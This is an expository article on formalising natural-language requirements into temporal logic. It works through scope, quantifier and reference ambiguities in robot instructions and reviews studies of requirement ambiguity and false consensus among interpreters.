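# Ambiguous instructions and formal specifications: how one expert's formula can miss what the user meant

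## From an instruction in words to a formal specification

A formal specification is a formula that states which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Its semantics are exact, meaning that fixed rules determine whether any recorded run of the system satisfies the formula. English has no such rules, but many requirements are first written in English or another ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into a formula. This translation is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when a program does it, today usually a language model.

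### What the formula is for, and who writes it

Engineers use a specification in several ways. In model checking, a program takes a model of the system, M, and a formula, φ, and searches for a run of M that violates φ. Any such run is a counterexample that engineers can study, and if none exists, they have a proof that M satisfies φ. Runtime monitoring checks the real system against φ while it operates and flags violations as they happen. Synthesis starts from φ and constructs a controller or a plan that satisfies it.

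All of these take φ as given. Rozier (2016) applies the programmers' rule "garbage in, garbage out" to them in *Specification*, a paper on formal methods for aircraft and spacecraft. The rule also holds for synthesis, where the phrase "correct by construction" can mislead. Quartey (2026) explains in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a thesis on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, that a synthesized plan is correct relative to its formula and its model of the world. The formula may still not express what the user wanted.

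Writing φ requires expertise. If people are to write it, Rozier sees two options, which are to train the system's designers in temporal logic or to pair them with a formal-methods team. Both take time. In one study of an automated air traffic control design, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, which the computer then checked in less than 10. A follow-on study of a more complex version took over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks, which averaged about five minutes each. These figures include work on the system model, so they overstate the time spent on the formulas alone, but in both studies preparation took much longer than checking.

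The people who know what a system should do often cannot write the formula themselves. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) describe how domain engineers and end users usually hold the requirements, while a small pool of specialists translates them. Language models have made translation much easier, but one party still states the task in words, another writes the formula, and the first often cannot read the result.

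### Traces and temporal operators

A trace is a record of one run of a system. In the simplest case, it is a sequence of steps, each listing which basic statements are true, such as "the robot is in the kitchen" or "the door is open". A moving robot's trace is usually called a trajectory. A formula about traces joins basic statements with the connectives of ordinary logic (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or") and with operators that refer to later steps. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted such operators from the logic of tense to reason about programs, where the order of events matters. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four that are used very often.

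| Operator | Name | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true one step later | X open: the door is open at the next step |
| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later step | F kitchen: the robot gets to the kitchen sooner or later |
| G p | always | p is true now and at every later step | G ¬stairs: the robot never goes on the stairs |
| p U q | until | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that | ¬hall U charged: the robot keeps out of the hall until its battery is charged, and the battery does get charged |

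Although the definitions are short, it is easy to write a formula that accepts runs the writer did not intend. For example, "go to the kitchen, then the fridge" could be translated as F(k ∧ F f), where k stands for "the robot is at the kitchen" and f for "the robot is at the fridge". Quartey describes unintended runs that satisfy this formula. In one, the robot visits the fridge first, then the kitchen, then the fridge again. In another, the robot is at both places in the same step, which is allowed because F includes the present. Changing the inner part to X F f requires a fridge visit strictly after the kitchen visit, but still allows an earlier fridge visit. Ruling that out requires a further condition, (¬f) U k.

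LTL orders steps but cannot express a duration in seconds. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a logic that can, now known as signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements are conditions on measured quantities, such as "speed is below 2", and its temporal operators carry time bounds. If time is measured in seconds, F[0,10] p is true when p holds at some time in the next ten seconds, and G[0,10] p is true when p holds throughout them. The operators can be nested, as in an example from circuit simulation in a later article by Maler and Ničković. Once a trigger rises, a signal x must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. The required response is written F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1), where F[0,600] requires the period below 1 to start within 600 time units and G[0,300] requires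 it to last at least 300.

Ye and Yin gave a small language model a sentence saying that a projector room's blackout blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The model produced F[0,300] blind_closed, which holds even if the blind closes for an instant and then reopens. The user wanted G[0,300] blind_closed, which differs by one letter and requires the blind to stay closed for the full five minutes.

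Time bounds also make it possible to check a formula against a finite recording. No finite recording can confirm G ¬b, since b might still occur later, but ten seconds of recording are enough to decide G[0,10] ¬b. STL also assigns each run a number, its robustness, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. For a G formula, this number comes from the worst moment in the interval, and for an F formula, from the best. If the basic statement measures the distance to a forbidden region, the robustness of "always stay out" is the distance at the closest approach. Planners can use robustness to prefer a path with some margin over one that barely complies.

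### Equivalence and entailment

Two formulas can look different but mean the same thing. For example, G p ("always p") is equivalent to ¬F ¬p ("it is not the case that eventually not p"). In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare formulas by meaning, which they take to be the set of cases that make a formula true. Their work is on programs, so their cases are pairs of inputs and outputs. For temporal formulas, the cases are traces, and two formulas are equivalent when exactly the same traces satisfy both.

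Formula u entails formula v when every trace that satisfies u also satisfies v. Acar and Goldweber (2026) use this relation in *Safe Autoformalization* to rank formulas by strength. If u entails v but v does not entail u, then u is stronger and accepts fewer traces. If each entails the other, they are equivalent. In the kitchen example, F(k ∧ X F f) entails F(k ∧ F f), because a strictly later fridge visit is also a fridge visit "now or later". The converse fails on a run where the robot is at both places during one step and at neither during any other step.

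Acar and Goldweber are interested in formulas that decide which software or configuration may go into service. A formula that is too weak lets unsafe cases through, and one that is too strong rejects correct ones, so a stronger formula is not necessarily better.

A solver, a program that decides questions of logic, can often check whether one formula entails another, but no program can check a formula against what the user meant in the same way. Dai and colleagues assign a set of cases to the user's text as well as to the formula. The text's set contains the cases the user intends, and if the text is ambiguous, it depends on the reading the user has in mind. A formula is correct if its cases are exactly these, but only the user knows the set, so the comparison cannot be automated. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) face the same difficulty in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*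 when they define formalisation as a translation that preserves meaning according to some criterion of equivalence. They concede that the criterion is hard to state for a language as ambiguous as English, and add a second, computable criterion to stand in for it.

In practice, people end up judging the translations by eye. For *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), researchers had six language models translate 15 requirements five times each and inspected all 450 formulas by hand.

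### One sentence, two formulas

Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, build their work around a short instruction for a mobile robot:

> Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A.

A, B and C are regions on a map, and in a formula each letter stands for the statement that the robot is in that region. The instruction has at least two formalisations:

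φ₁ = F[0,10]B ∨ (F[0,10]C ∧ G[0,10]¬A)

φ₂ = F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10]¬A

In words, φ₁ is true when the robot is in B at some time during the ten seconds, or else is in C at some time during the ten seconds and in A at no time. φ₂ is true when the robot is in B or C at some time during the ten seconds and stays out of A for all of them. The disagreement is about scope, the part of the sentence to which "while avoiding A" applies. In φ₁ it applies to "reach C" only, in φ₂ to the whole choice between B and C. Both are sound readings of the English. (Fushimi and colleagues have a program that derives the two formulas from the grammar of the sentence and scores them.)

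Two trajectories show the difference. Fushimi and colleagues count time in whole steps, so at one step per second each trajectory is a list of eleven positions, from second 0 to second 10. A dash marks open ground.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | – | – | – | A | A | – | B | B | B | B | B |
| Detour | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | B | B |

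On the shortcut, the robot is in B at second 6, so F[0,10]B is true. That is one side of the "or" in φ₁, and only one side has to be true, so the shortcut satisfies φ₁ even though the robot enters A. φ₂ is an "and", so both its parts have to be true. The robot reaches B or C in time, but it is in A at second 3, so G[0,10]¬A is false and the shortcut does not satisfy φ₂.

On the detour, the robot is in B at second 9, so φ₁ is again true. It is not in A at any second from 0 to 10, so both parts of φ₂ are also true.

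Suppose the robot reached B at second 6 without entering A, then entered A at second 8. That run violates φ₂, because G[0,10]¬A covers all ten seconds, including those after the robot arrives. A user who only wanted the robot to keep out of A on the way would need a formula built with until: (¬A) U[0,10] ((B ∨ C) ∧ ¬A). Quartey writes avoidance up to a goal in this form. Choosing φ₂ therefore means deciding how long the robot must avoid A, as well as deciding the scope.

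φ₂ is stronger than φ₁. In any trajectory that satisfies φ₂, the robot never enters A during the ten seconds and is in B or C at some point. If it is in B, then F[0,10]B is true, and so is φ₁. If it is in C, then F[0,10]C and G[0,10]¬A are both true, which satisfies the other disjunct of φ₁. So φ₂ entails φ₁. The reverse does not hold, because the shortcut satisfies φ₁ but not φ₂.

The same reasoning shows that the two formulas differ on exactly those runs in which the robot visits both A and B within the ten seconds. A trajectory that satisfies φ₁ but violates φ₂ must enter A, because it does reach B or C in time. A trajectory that enters A can satisfy φ₁ only by reaching B. The choice of formula therefore makes no difference for a robot that heads for C and never goes near B.

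A planner working from φ₁ may send the robot straight through A on its way to B. If the user meant φ₂, and A is a wet floor or a place where people are working, the plan is wrong even though it satisfies φ₁. If the user meant φ₁ and the planner works from φ₂, the robot takes a longer route around A, or the planner reports that no plan exists when the only route that reaches B within ten seconds crosses A.

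### Single-expert formalisation

Someone who must give a planner a single formula has to choose one reading of the instruction. Single-expert formalisation means producing one formula from one formaliser's reading of a text and treating that formula as the text's meaning. The formaliser may be an engineer or a language model. Fushimi and colleagues observe that methods for translating ordinary language into temporal logic have mostly worked this way, predicting a single best formula. Evaluation tends to follow the same pattern in the neighbouring field of first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". In their survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) find that direct evaluation compares a system's output with one reference formula, though they also note that a sentence need not have a unique formalisation.

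A misformalisation is a formula that does not express the intended meaning, which is the reading the user had in mind, so far as the user had settled on one. It can happen in two ways. With the blackout blind, the sentence was clear but the language model encoded it wrongly, and anyone fluent in STL who compared the sentence with the formula would catch the error. The second way is for an engineer to write φ₁ for a user who meant φ₂. That formula correctly expresses a legitimate reading of the sentence, so a second expert who reads the sentence the same way will approve it. Ye and Yin treat the user's intent, the words and the formula as three separate things because even a perfect translation from words to formula cannot recover what the user never put into the words.

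The planner, the monitor and the model checker all receive φ₁, and nothing in φ₁ shows that φ₂ was also a possible reading. The question is what is lost when one formula replaces a sentence with several readings, and whether the people who rely on the resulting plans and proofs can notice the loss.

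## Why one sentence has several valid readings

The robot instruction has two readings because English grammar does not fix how much of the instruction "while avoiding A" applies to. Scope is only one source of extra readings. In the lecture slides *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, Berry (2007) groups the sources by level: word meaning, grammatical structure, the logic of the whole sentence, and the situation in which somebody says it. These groups overlap, and it is more useful for a formaliser to ask which part of the formula changes between readings.

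### Word sense

"Drive to the bank" becomes F r if the bank is the side of a river and F m if it is a place that keeps money. The two formulas differ only in their basic statement. Words with several senses are the norm in English. *Avoiding Ambiguity in Requirements Specifications* (Tjong, 2008) cites the Oxford English Dictionary's figure that the 500 most used words average 23 meanings each. Context usually shows which sense is meant, but not always. "OS" can abbreviate "open source" or "operating system", and a document about an open source operating system may use it for both.

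Small words can also be ambiguous, and each reading then needs different operators. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) collected the sentence "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" for *nl2spec*, a tool that uses a language model to translate English into LTL. The expert who wrote the sentence meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where → stands for "if … then". Here b must hold at the same step as a or one step later. The tool produced G(a → X X b), in which b must hold exactly two steps later. Another reader might want b to hold at both of the following steps, which is G(a → (X b ∧ X X b)).

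### Attachment and scope

In Tjong's example "I saw the girl with the telescope", the last three words can attach to "the girl" or to "saw". The formula is either Saw(I, girl) ∧ Has(girl, telescope) or Saw(I, girl) ∧ Uses(I, telescope). The choice between φ₁ and φ₂ for the robot is of the same kind. When the task is a sequence, attachment also affects how long a condition lasts. Fushimi and colleagues consider a robot that must reach B within 10 seconds and then C within another 15 "while avoiding A":

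F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15]C ∧ G[0,15]¬A)

F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15]C) ∧ G[0,25]¬A

In the upper formula, the robot must avoid A for 15 seconds after it arrives at B. In the lower one, it must avoid A for the first 25 seconds.

The scope of a negation can also be ambiguous. "The system shall not receive LVL0 and LVL1 data", another of Tjong's examples, can forbid both kinds of data, G(¬p ∧ ¬q), or forbid only their arrival at the same time, G ¬(p ∧ q). The word "only" causes more trouble, because English speakers tend to put it before the verb regardless of what it limits. Berry finds three sensible readings of "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." For any given message, let s mean that the filter considers it spam, m that the filter marks it, and d that the filter deletes it. If the filter marks spam but doesn't delete it, the formula is s → (m ∧ ¬d). If spam is the only mail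 it marks, the formula is m → s. The writer may also have meant both. Neither formula implies the other, since a filter that deletes all spam without marking it satisfies m → s but not s → (m ∧ ¬d), while a filter that marks every message and deletes none satisfies s → (m ∧ ¬d) but violates m → s as soon as an ordinary message arrives.

### Quantifier order

"Every robot reports to a supervisor" doesn't specify whether all the robots report to the same supervisor. Let R(x, y) mean that robot x reports to supervisor y, and write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one". The sentence can be read as ∀x ∃y R(x, y), which means that each robot reports to some supervisor, or as ∃y ∀x R(x, y), which means that all the robots report to the same supervisor. The second formula is stronger, because if all the robots share a supervisor, then each robot has one.

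Berry's example is "All the lights in any room have a single on-off switch." In Berry's formulas, ∃! means "there is exactly one" and S(x, y) means "x is the switch of light y". Berry writes ∀y ∃!x S(x, y) for the reading in which each light has a switch of its own and ∃!x ∀y S(x, y) for the reading in which all the lights share one. Berry's prose also distinguishes two versions of "a switch of its own": one in which no other light uses that switch, and a more obscure one in which another light may. The first formula allows lights to share a switch, so it fits the obscure version. A homeowner who wants a separate switch for every light needs to add the condition that no switch serves two lights.

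### Operator precedence

When a sentence contains several connectives, someone must decide which applies first. For the sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the expert in the study by Cosler and colleagues wrote (a U b) ∨ G a. If the "or" falls inside the "until", the formula is a U (b ∨ G a) instead. Cosler and colleagues use this sentence to introduce the problem of ambiguity, and their tool gave the expert's formula only after a user added the brackets.

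Here, however, the brackets do not change the meaning. If a U (b ∨ G a) is true, then a holds until some step where either b is true, which gives a U b, or a holds forever from then on, which gives G a. Conversely, a U b and G a each imply a U (b ∨ G a). The same traces therefore satisfy both a U (b ∨ G a) and (a U b) ∨ G a, so choosing either formula cannot introduce an error.

The brackets do matter when the sentence has a condition. In another of the experts' sentences, the condition is b and the consequence, one step later, is "c holds until a holds or always c holds". The expert's formula is b → X((c U a) ∨ G c). Someone who reads "or always c holds" as an alternative to the whole conditional would write (b → X(c U a)) ∨ G c. The two formulas differ on a trace where b is true at the first step, a is never true, and c is false at the first step but true ever after. The expert's formula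 is true on this trace because c always holds from the second step. The other formula is false because its left side is false when b is true and a never occurs, and its right side is false when c is false at the first step.

Formulas need brackets too, unless everyone knows the convention for leaving them out. In a notice to students, *LTL operator precedence rules*, Finkbeiner (2022) announced that the precedence order in the course notes did not match popular textbooks, and changed it so that "until" takes precedence over "and". Under the new rule, p ∧ q U r means p ∧ (q U r), but someone who applies "and" first reads it as (p ∧ q) U r. The new rule changed the meaning of formulas in an exercise the students already had.

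### Reference

A pronoun can refer to more than one thing. In Tjong's example, "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", "they" could mean the roads or the trucks. Let t mean that the trucks treat the roads, r that the roads are frozen and k that the trucks are frozen. The formula is (¬r) U (t ∧ ¬r) if "they" means the roads, and (¬k) U (t ∧ ¬k) if it means the trucks. Most readers will choose the roads because of what they know about winter, not because of the grammar. Both formulas require treatment even if nothing ever freezes. A road authority that wants to save salt in a mild winter would prefer F r → ((¬r) U (t ∧ ¬r)), which requires treatment only if the roads eventually freeze. So even after settling the pronoun, a formaliser has to decide whether "before" requires treatment when there is no freeze.

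### What people convey without stating it

People often mean more than their words state, and the unstated part is called implicature. Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, illustrates it with "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset." Listeners assume the speaker got on the horse first, although "and", taken strictly, only joins two statements.

Linguists test whether part of an interpretation is an implicature by checking whether further words can remove it without contradiction. "Open the valve and start the pump, in either order" is consistent, so the order is an implicature and not part of the meaning of "and". Adding "but leave the valve shut" instead creates a contradiction, because the speaker stated that the valve should be opened. The formula for the stated instruction is F v ∧ F p, where v means that the operator opens the valve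 and p that the operator starts the pump. Adding the implied order gives F(v ∧ X F p).

Listeners assume that the events in a story happened in the order in which the speaker lists them, as in Gordon's sentence "I wrote the formal specification, ran the model checker, and fixed some bugs." Adding "but not in that order" cancels the assumption. Temporal logic has no such default. A formaliser who wants to keep the order has to nest the operators, as in F(w ∧ X F(c ∧ X F b)). The formula F w ∧ F c ∧ F b requires only that all three events happen, in any order.

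Which formula is right depends on the situation. If the pump will burn out when the valve is closed, the user certainly meant the order. If the two jobs are unrelated, enforcing an order could delay the work or make a plan impossible. The cancellation test shows that the order is unstated, but not whether the user wants it.

Many English sentences can also describe either a habit or a single occasion. Gordon's example is "The door will open when you approach." As a habit, it means that the door opens at every approach, G(a → d). As a remark about one visit, it is closer to F(a ∧ d), which is true even if the door opens at only one approach. The words alone often don't show which reading is meant. For example, "Close the door when you leave the lab" could be a standing rule or a request for this evening.

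### Vague, incomplete and mistaken requirements

Some unclear requirements have only one reading. Tjong distinguishes ambiguity, where a statement has more than one distinct meaning, from vagueness, where it has one meaning but no sharp line between the cases in which it is true and those in which it is false. "Fast response time" is vague. Its formalisation is G(q → F[0,T] r), where q is a request and r a response, and a range of values for T would be defensible. Offering the user two or three readings to choose from does not help much here, because someone has to set a value for T.

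Other sentences are underspecified, meaning that they omit something the formula needs. "Reach B" has an obvious translation into LTL, F B, but in the STL of Fushimi and colleagues every temporal operator takes a time interval, and the sentence doesn't give one. Their method assumes that the text states the time limit. They leave sentences without one to future work, for which they suggest using default values or asking the user. The user may not have thought of a limit, in which case there is no intended value for the formaliser to recover.

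Some translations are plain errors that no reading of the English supports. For example, Cosler and colleagues' tool translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires a to hold at every step. The writer can also make a mistake. Berry counts a misplaced "only" as a language error and insists that "I only nap after lunch" means that napping is the only thing I do after lunch. Berry also says that most native speakers take it to mean that I nap at no other time. A formaliser who applies Berry's rule to their sentences will therefore often get the wrong formula, so it seems safer to treat such sentences as ambiguous.

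People often group vagueness and ambiguity together. Tjong's thesis distinguishes the two but then uses "ambiguity" for both, because in either case the reader cannot know what the requirement means. Counts of "ambiguous" requirements therefore usually include vague ones.

### How readings multiply

If n connectives join n + 1 phrases, the number of ways to bracket them is the Catalan number C(2n, n)/(n + 1), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. This gives 2 ways for two connectives, 5 for three, 14 for four and 16,796 for ten.

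The running example has two connectives, "or" and "while", so it has two bracketings, φ₁ and φ₂. Fushimi and colleagues also tested a sentence with three connectives. Without its time limits of 10 seconds for B, 15 for C and 5 for D, the sentence is "Reach B and then reach C or reach D while avoiding A". All five of its bracketings give different formulas. In the left column, each letter stands for reaching that region within its time limit.

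| Bracketing | Formula |
|---|---|
| B then (C or (D while ¬A)) | F[0,10](B ∧ (F[0,15]C ∨ (F[0,5]D ∧ G[0,5]¬A))) |
| B then ((C or D) while ¬A) | F[0,10](B ∧ (F[0,15]C ∨ F[0,5]D) ∧ G[0,15]¬A) |
| (B then C) or (D while ¬A) | F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15]C) ∨ (F[0,5]D ∧ G[0,5]¬A) |
| (B then (C or D)) while ¬A | F[0,10](B ∧ (F[0,15]C ∨ F[0,5]D)) ∧ G[0,25]¬A |
| ((B then C) or D) while ¬A | (F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15]C) ∨ F[0,5]D) ∧ G[0,25]¬A |

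The differences between the formulas are large. A robot that drives straight to D in four seconds and stays there, never entering A or B, satisfies the third and fifth formulas. It violates the rest, which all require a visit to B. A robot that is in B at second 8, in A at second 9, in C at second 12, and on open ground at all other times satisfies only the first and third.

Different bracketings can give the same formula. Replacing "or" with another "and then" gives an instruction to reach B, then C, then D while avoiding A. This instruction also has three connectives and five bracketings, but only three distinct formulas, because sequencing is associative, meaning that grouping the steps differently changes nothing if their order stays fixed. (B then C) then (D while ¬A) is therefore equivalent to B then (C then (D while ¬A)), and ((B then C) then D) while ¬A is equivalent to (B then (C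 then D)) while ¬A. The remaining bracketing, B then ((C then D) while ¬A), matches no other. The three formulas require the robot to avoid A for 5 seconds from its arrival at C, for 20 seconds from its arrival at B, or for 30 seconds from the start.

Bracketing is also independent of most of the other choices. If "while avoiding A" could apply either until arrival or for the full time, the five formulas in the table become as many as ten, and a pronoun with two possible referents could double that to twenty. These counts are upper limits because some combinations will mean the same thing or make no sense.

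Real requirements have many grammatical analyses. In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) ran 102 Dutch requirements from an industrial project through a parser capped at 50 analyses per requirement. It could parse 95 of them and found a single analysis for only one. The median was 47. Many of these analyses do not differ in meaning, and a human reader would never think of most of the others, so the number of parses is a poor guide to how many readings a formaliser needs to consider.

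### Tests for an unambiguous requirement

In its 1993 recommended practice for software requirements, the engineering association IEEE defined a specification as unambiguous if and only if "every requirement stated therein has only one interpretation". Berry objects that no specification meets this definition, although useful specifications exist.

Alan Davis proposed a practical test, which is to ask ten people what a sentence from the specification means. If they give more than one interpretation, the sentence is probably ambiguous. Berry replies that an eleventh person might still find another, just as a program that has passed ten tests can fail the next. If one reader in ten would understand a sentence differently, and the ten answer independently, they will all give the majority reading about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Ten colleagues from one department are less independent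 than that. Berry still thinks the test captures what makes a specification useful, which is being unambiguous for most practical purposes.

### How often context settles the reading

"All persons have a unique national insurance number" has the same structure as the sentence about light switches, yet hardly anyone takes it to mean that the whole population shares one number. Readers know enough about the subject to rule out that reading before they notice it. Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, calls an ambiguity innocuous if context leaves one viable interpretation and nocuous if it leaves several. If nearly all ambiguities are innocuous, keeping track of several readings may be wasted effort.

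The few case studies that have looked for disastrous software failures caused by customers and developers unknowingly disagreeing about a requirement found very little evidence of them. Researchers in the field had assumed otherwise, and Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warned that such failures can happen.

De Bruijn and Dekkers chose to study a project that the customer cancelled in 2009, after it had taken over 40,000 hours against an estimate of 10,000 and independent testers had found more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor blamed many of these issues on ambiguous requirements. Three outside professionals each wrote down an interpretation of 102 sampled requirements. They agreed on 36, had two interpretations of 41 and three of 25, so 66 were ambiguous. A separate review with a checklist found more than 80 ambiguous requirements, but it marked 58 as vague, more than for any other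 type of ambiguity.

De Bruijn and Dekkers then traced the causes of 40 of the 109 most serious issues that concerned the requirements. They included all five that had looked like products of ambiguity on a first reading, which should have raised the number traced to ambiguity. Only one of the 40 was caused by ambiguity. Its requirement called for batch processing "within a reasonable time frame", which is vague rather than open to rival readings. Improving the performance took about 550 hours, roughly 2 per cent of the overrun.

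*Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result for a successful project with 205 requirements. According to Ribeiro's summary, ambiguity caused 3 of the 100 defects examined, and all three were cheap to repair.

Both studies sampled at random, and Ribeiro points out that a random sample can easily miss a rare but expensive ambiguity. Ribeiro therefore searched the complete specifications of three projects at one company for types of ambiguity that people tend to miss, such as those involving "only", pronouns and plurals. Readers will not raise an ambiguity they have not noticed, so it should remain after every review. The search found 18 cases in 277 pages, 12 of them in the shortest document. Ribeiro asked the projects' chief requirements engineers about the four that seemed most dangerous. None had been aware of the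 ambiguity, but all reported that their teams had understood the requirement the same way, so the ambiguity had done no harm. *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020) describes the work as an attempt to falsify the two earlier results, which it failed to do.

Five projects and four interview questions are not much evidence, and a chief engineer may not know how every colleague understood a sentence. Still, the results are consistent, and they make it hard to argue that ambiguous requirements regularly ruin software projects.

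These studies are weaker evidence about formalisation, because the people in these projects had time to reach a common understanding. De Bruijn and Dekkers report that the contractor recognised from the start that the requirements were unclear and held workshops with the customer to clarify them, and Ribeiro credits the harmless outcome to continual discussion within the teams. A formaliser who receives a sentence and returns a formula may have no such discussion.

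A formula can also require decisions that readers have never had to make, even when they agree on what a sentence means. One requirement in the cancelled project asked for an overview of old and new values "with difference percentages". All three professionals understood it the same way. But de Bruijn and Dekkers observe that writing it as a calculation requires choosing whether to divide by the old value or the new one. If a value rises from 80 to 100, the difference is 25 per cent of the old value and 20 per cent of the new.

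## How experts formalise the same text differently

The three professionals who agreed about "difference percentages" never had to decide how to calculate them, because nobody had asked them for a formula. People who formalise the text do have to decide, but many choose a reading without noticing, and a colleague who chooses a different one may not notice either.

### Choosing a reading without noticing

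Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, point out that people can miss the second reading of an ambiguous sentence at first, yet recognise it easily once somebody mentions it. One of their examples is "Visiting relatives can be annoying", which can refer to either going to see relatives or having them to stay. Similarly, someone who takes "while avoiding A" to cover the whole robot instruction would probably write φ₂ without considering φ₁, but understand φ₁ at once if a colleague had written it. The chief engineers Ribeiro interviewed had missed ambiguities in their own documents in the same way.

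Sometimes even close attention to a sentence won't reveal that it is ambiguous. Solan and colleagues describe an 1864 English case about a contract for cotton to be carried from Bombay to Liverpool on a ship named Peerless. Two ships of that name made the voyage, one sailing in October and the other in December. The price of cotton fell between their arrivals, and the buyer refused the cotton that came on the second ship. The court found for the buyer because the parties had different transactions in mind. Neither side could deny the ambiguity once they knew about both ships, but to find it beforehand they would have needed to know something about shipping.

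Other differences remain after discussion. Everyone agrees that a table is furniture, but people disagree about whether a lamp is, even after the question is explained to them. Formalisers face this kind of disagreement when they define basic statements. For example, they have to decide whether the robot is in A when one wheel is over the boundary.

### Overestimating how many people agree

False consensus bias is people's tendency to think that their own view is more common than it is. Solan and colleagues tested for it with two terms from insurance contracts that courts had interpreted inconsistently. In the first experiment, 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park each read one short story. In one story, workers catch a lung disease from contaminated sand used in sandblasting, and the reader decides whether "pollution" caused the harm. In the other, blasting at a ski resort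 shakes and damages a neighbour's house, and the reader decides whether "earth movement" caused the damage. Readers then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. In a second experiment, 64 state and federal judges at a conference did the same task and also estimated how many other judges would agree with them.

The table gives the percentage of each group that chose each answer. The number in brackets is the percentage that those people expected, on average, to agree with them. For the judges, this number is their estimate of agreement among judges.

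| Group and term | Yes | No | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, "pollution" | 45.0 (60.5) | 41.7 (63.4) | 13.3 (38.4) |
| Public, "earth movement" | 40.0 (67.4) | 40.0 (63.1) | 20.0 (36.5) |
| Judges, "pollution" | 12.1 (69.5) | 60.6 (68.8) | 27.3 (77.2) |
| Judges, "earth movement" | 22.6 (71.0) | 71.0 (72.5) | 6.5 (79.0) |

Members of the public were almost evenly split, but people on both sides thought they were in a clear majority. On average they overestimated how many others agreed with them by 19.4 percentage points for "pollution" and 23.5 for "earth movement". It made no significant difference whether a "yes" helped the insurance company or the policyholder, so the bias doesn't seem to come from taking sides.

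The judges agreed with one another more than the public did, but their estimates of how many colleagues shared their answer were about the same whether they were in the majority or not. On "earth movement", the 22 judges who answered "no" were almost exactly right, while the 7 who answered "yes" gave nearly the same estimate and were wrong by almost 50 points. Some overestimation is understandable, because people who know only their own reaction to a text have some reason to expect others to share it. But a judge could not have told from this sense of agreement which group they were in.

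Solan and colleagues chose terms that had already caused litigation, so their results describe hard cases. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, recruited 1,380 people online for a larger study with 25 insurance terms. They wrote three versions of each scenario, one clearly covered by the policy, one clearly not covered, and one controversial. In one scenario, the policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and in the controversial version a strong wind drives waves from a lake into the policyholder's house. The claim depends on whether "from" includes damage that the wind causes indirectly. Participants overestimated agreement on the controversial versions by 15.3 points on average. The bias varied a good deal between scenarios, and participants sometimes underestimated agreement where most people agreed.

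Waldon and colleagues also misjudged some of their own texts. They wrote some versions to be clearly outside the policy, but only 72 per cent of answers for those versions were "no". They suspect that false consensus bias affected how they wrote them. An engineer who considers a requirement clear could easily make the same mistake.

Both studies asked whether a word applies to an unusual event. Neither tested choices of grammar, such as the one between φ₁ and φ₂, so the claim that formalisers overestimate agreement about scope by similar amounts is an extrapolation. Warning formalisers about the bias may not help. Solan and colleagues cite an experiment by Krueger and Clement in which students still overestimated agreement after the experimenters had told them about it. Solan and colleagues advise judges to treat disagreement among judges as better evidence of ambiguity than any one judge's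 confidence. A formaliser could follow this advice by asking a colleague to formalise the same text without seeing the first formula.

### What a second formula can show

Two people can read a text the same way and still write different formulas for it. The formulas may be equivalent, like G p and ¬F ¬p, or one may be a mistake. Two formulas that are not equivalent reflect rival readings only if a competent reader could take the text to mean either one. This is true of φ₁ and φ₂, but G(a ∧ b) is a wrong translation of "whenever a holds, b holds as well". Several experiments have compared what different people write for the same text, but they are evidence of rival readings only to the extent that equivalent formulas and plain errors can be ruled out.

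### Five sentences in temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how people misunderstand LTL. They ran four rounds of experiments, and after the earlier rounds they reworded sentences that might have confused people. In the third round, researchers with LTL experience translated five short English sentences about coloured lights into formulas. Students who had taken a formal methods course translated the same sentences in the fourth. One sentence was "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row", where a "state" is a step of the trace. Greenman and colleagues found that researchers and learners made similar errors.

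Gordon checked whether each wrong answer from these two rounds, 15 by researchers and 25 by students, could have come from a known feature of the way English expresses time. This was possible for 12 of the researchers' mistakes and 12 of the students'. These counts cover only mistakes, so they don't show how often people got the sentences right. In 23 of the 24 cases, the formula left out something that the English conveyed. In the two examples below, r stands for "the red light is on".

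| Sentence, in short | Wrong formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| The red light is on at exactly one step, not necessarily the first | (¬r) U (r ∧ G ¬r) | (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) |
| Whenever the red light is on, it is off one step later and on again the step after that | r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r) | G(r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r)) |

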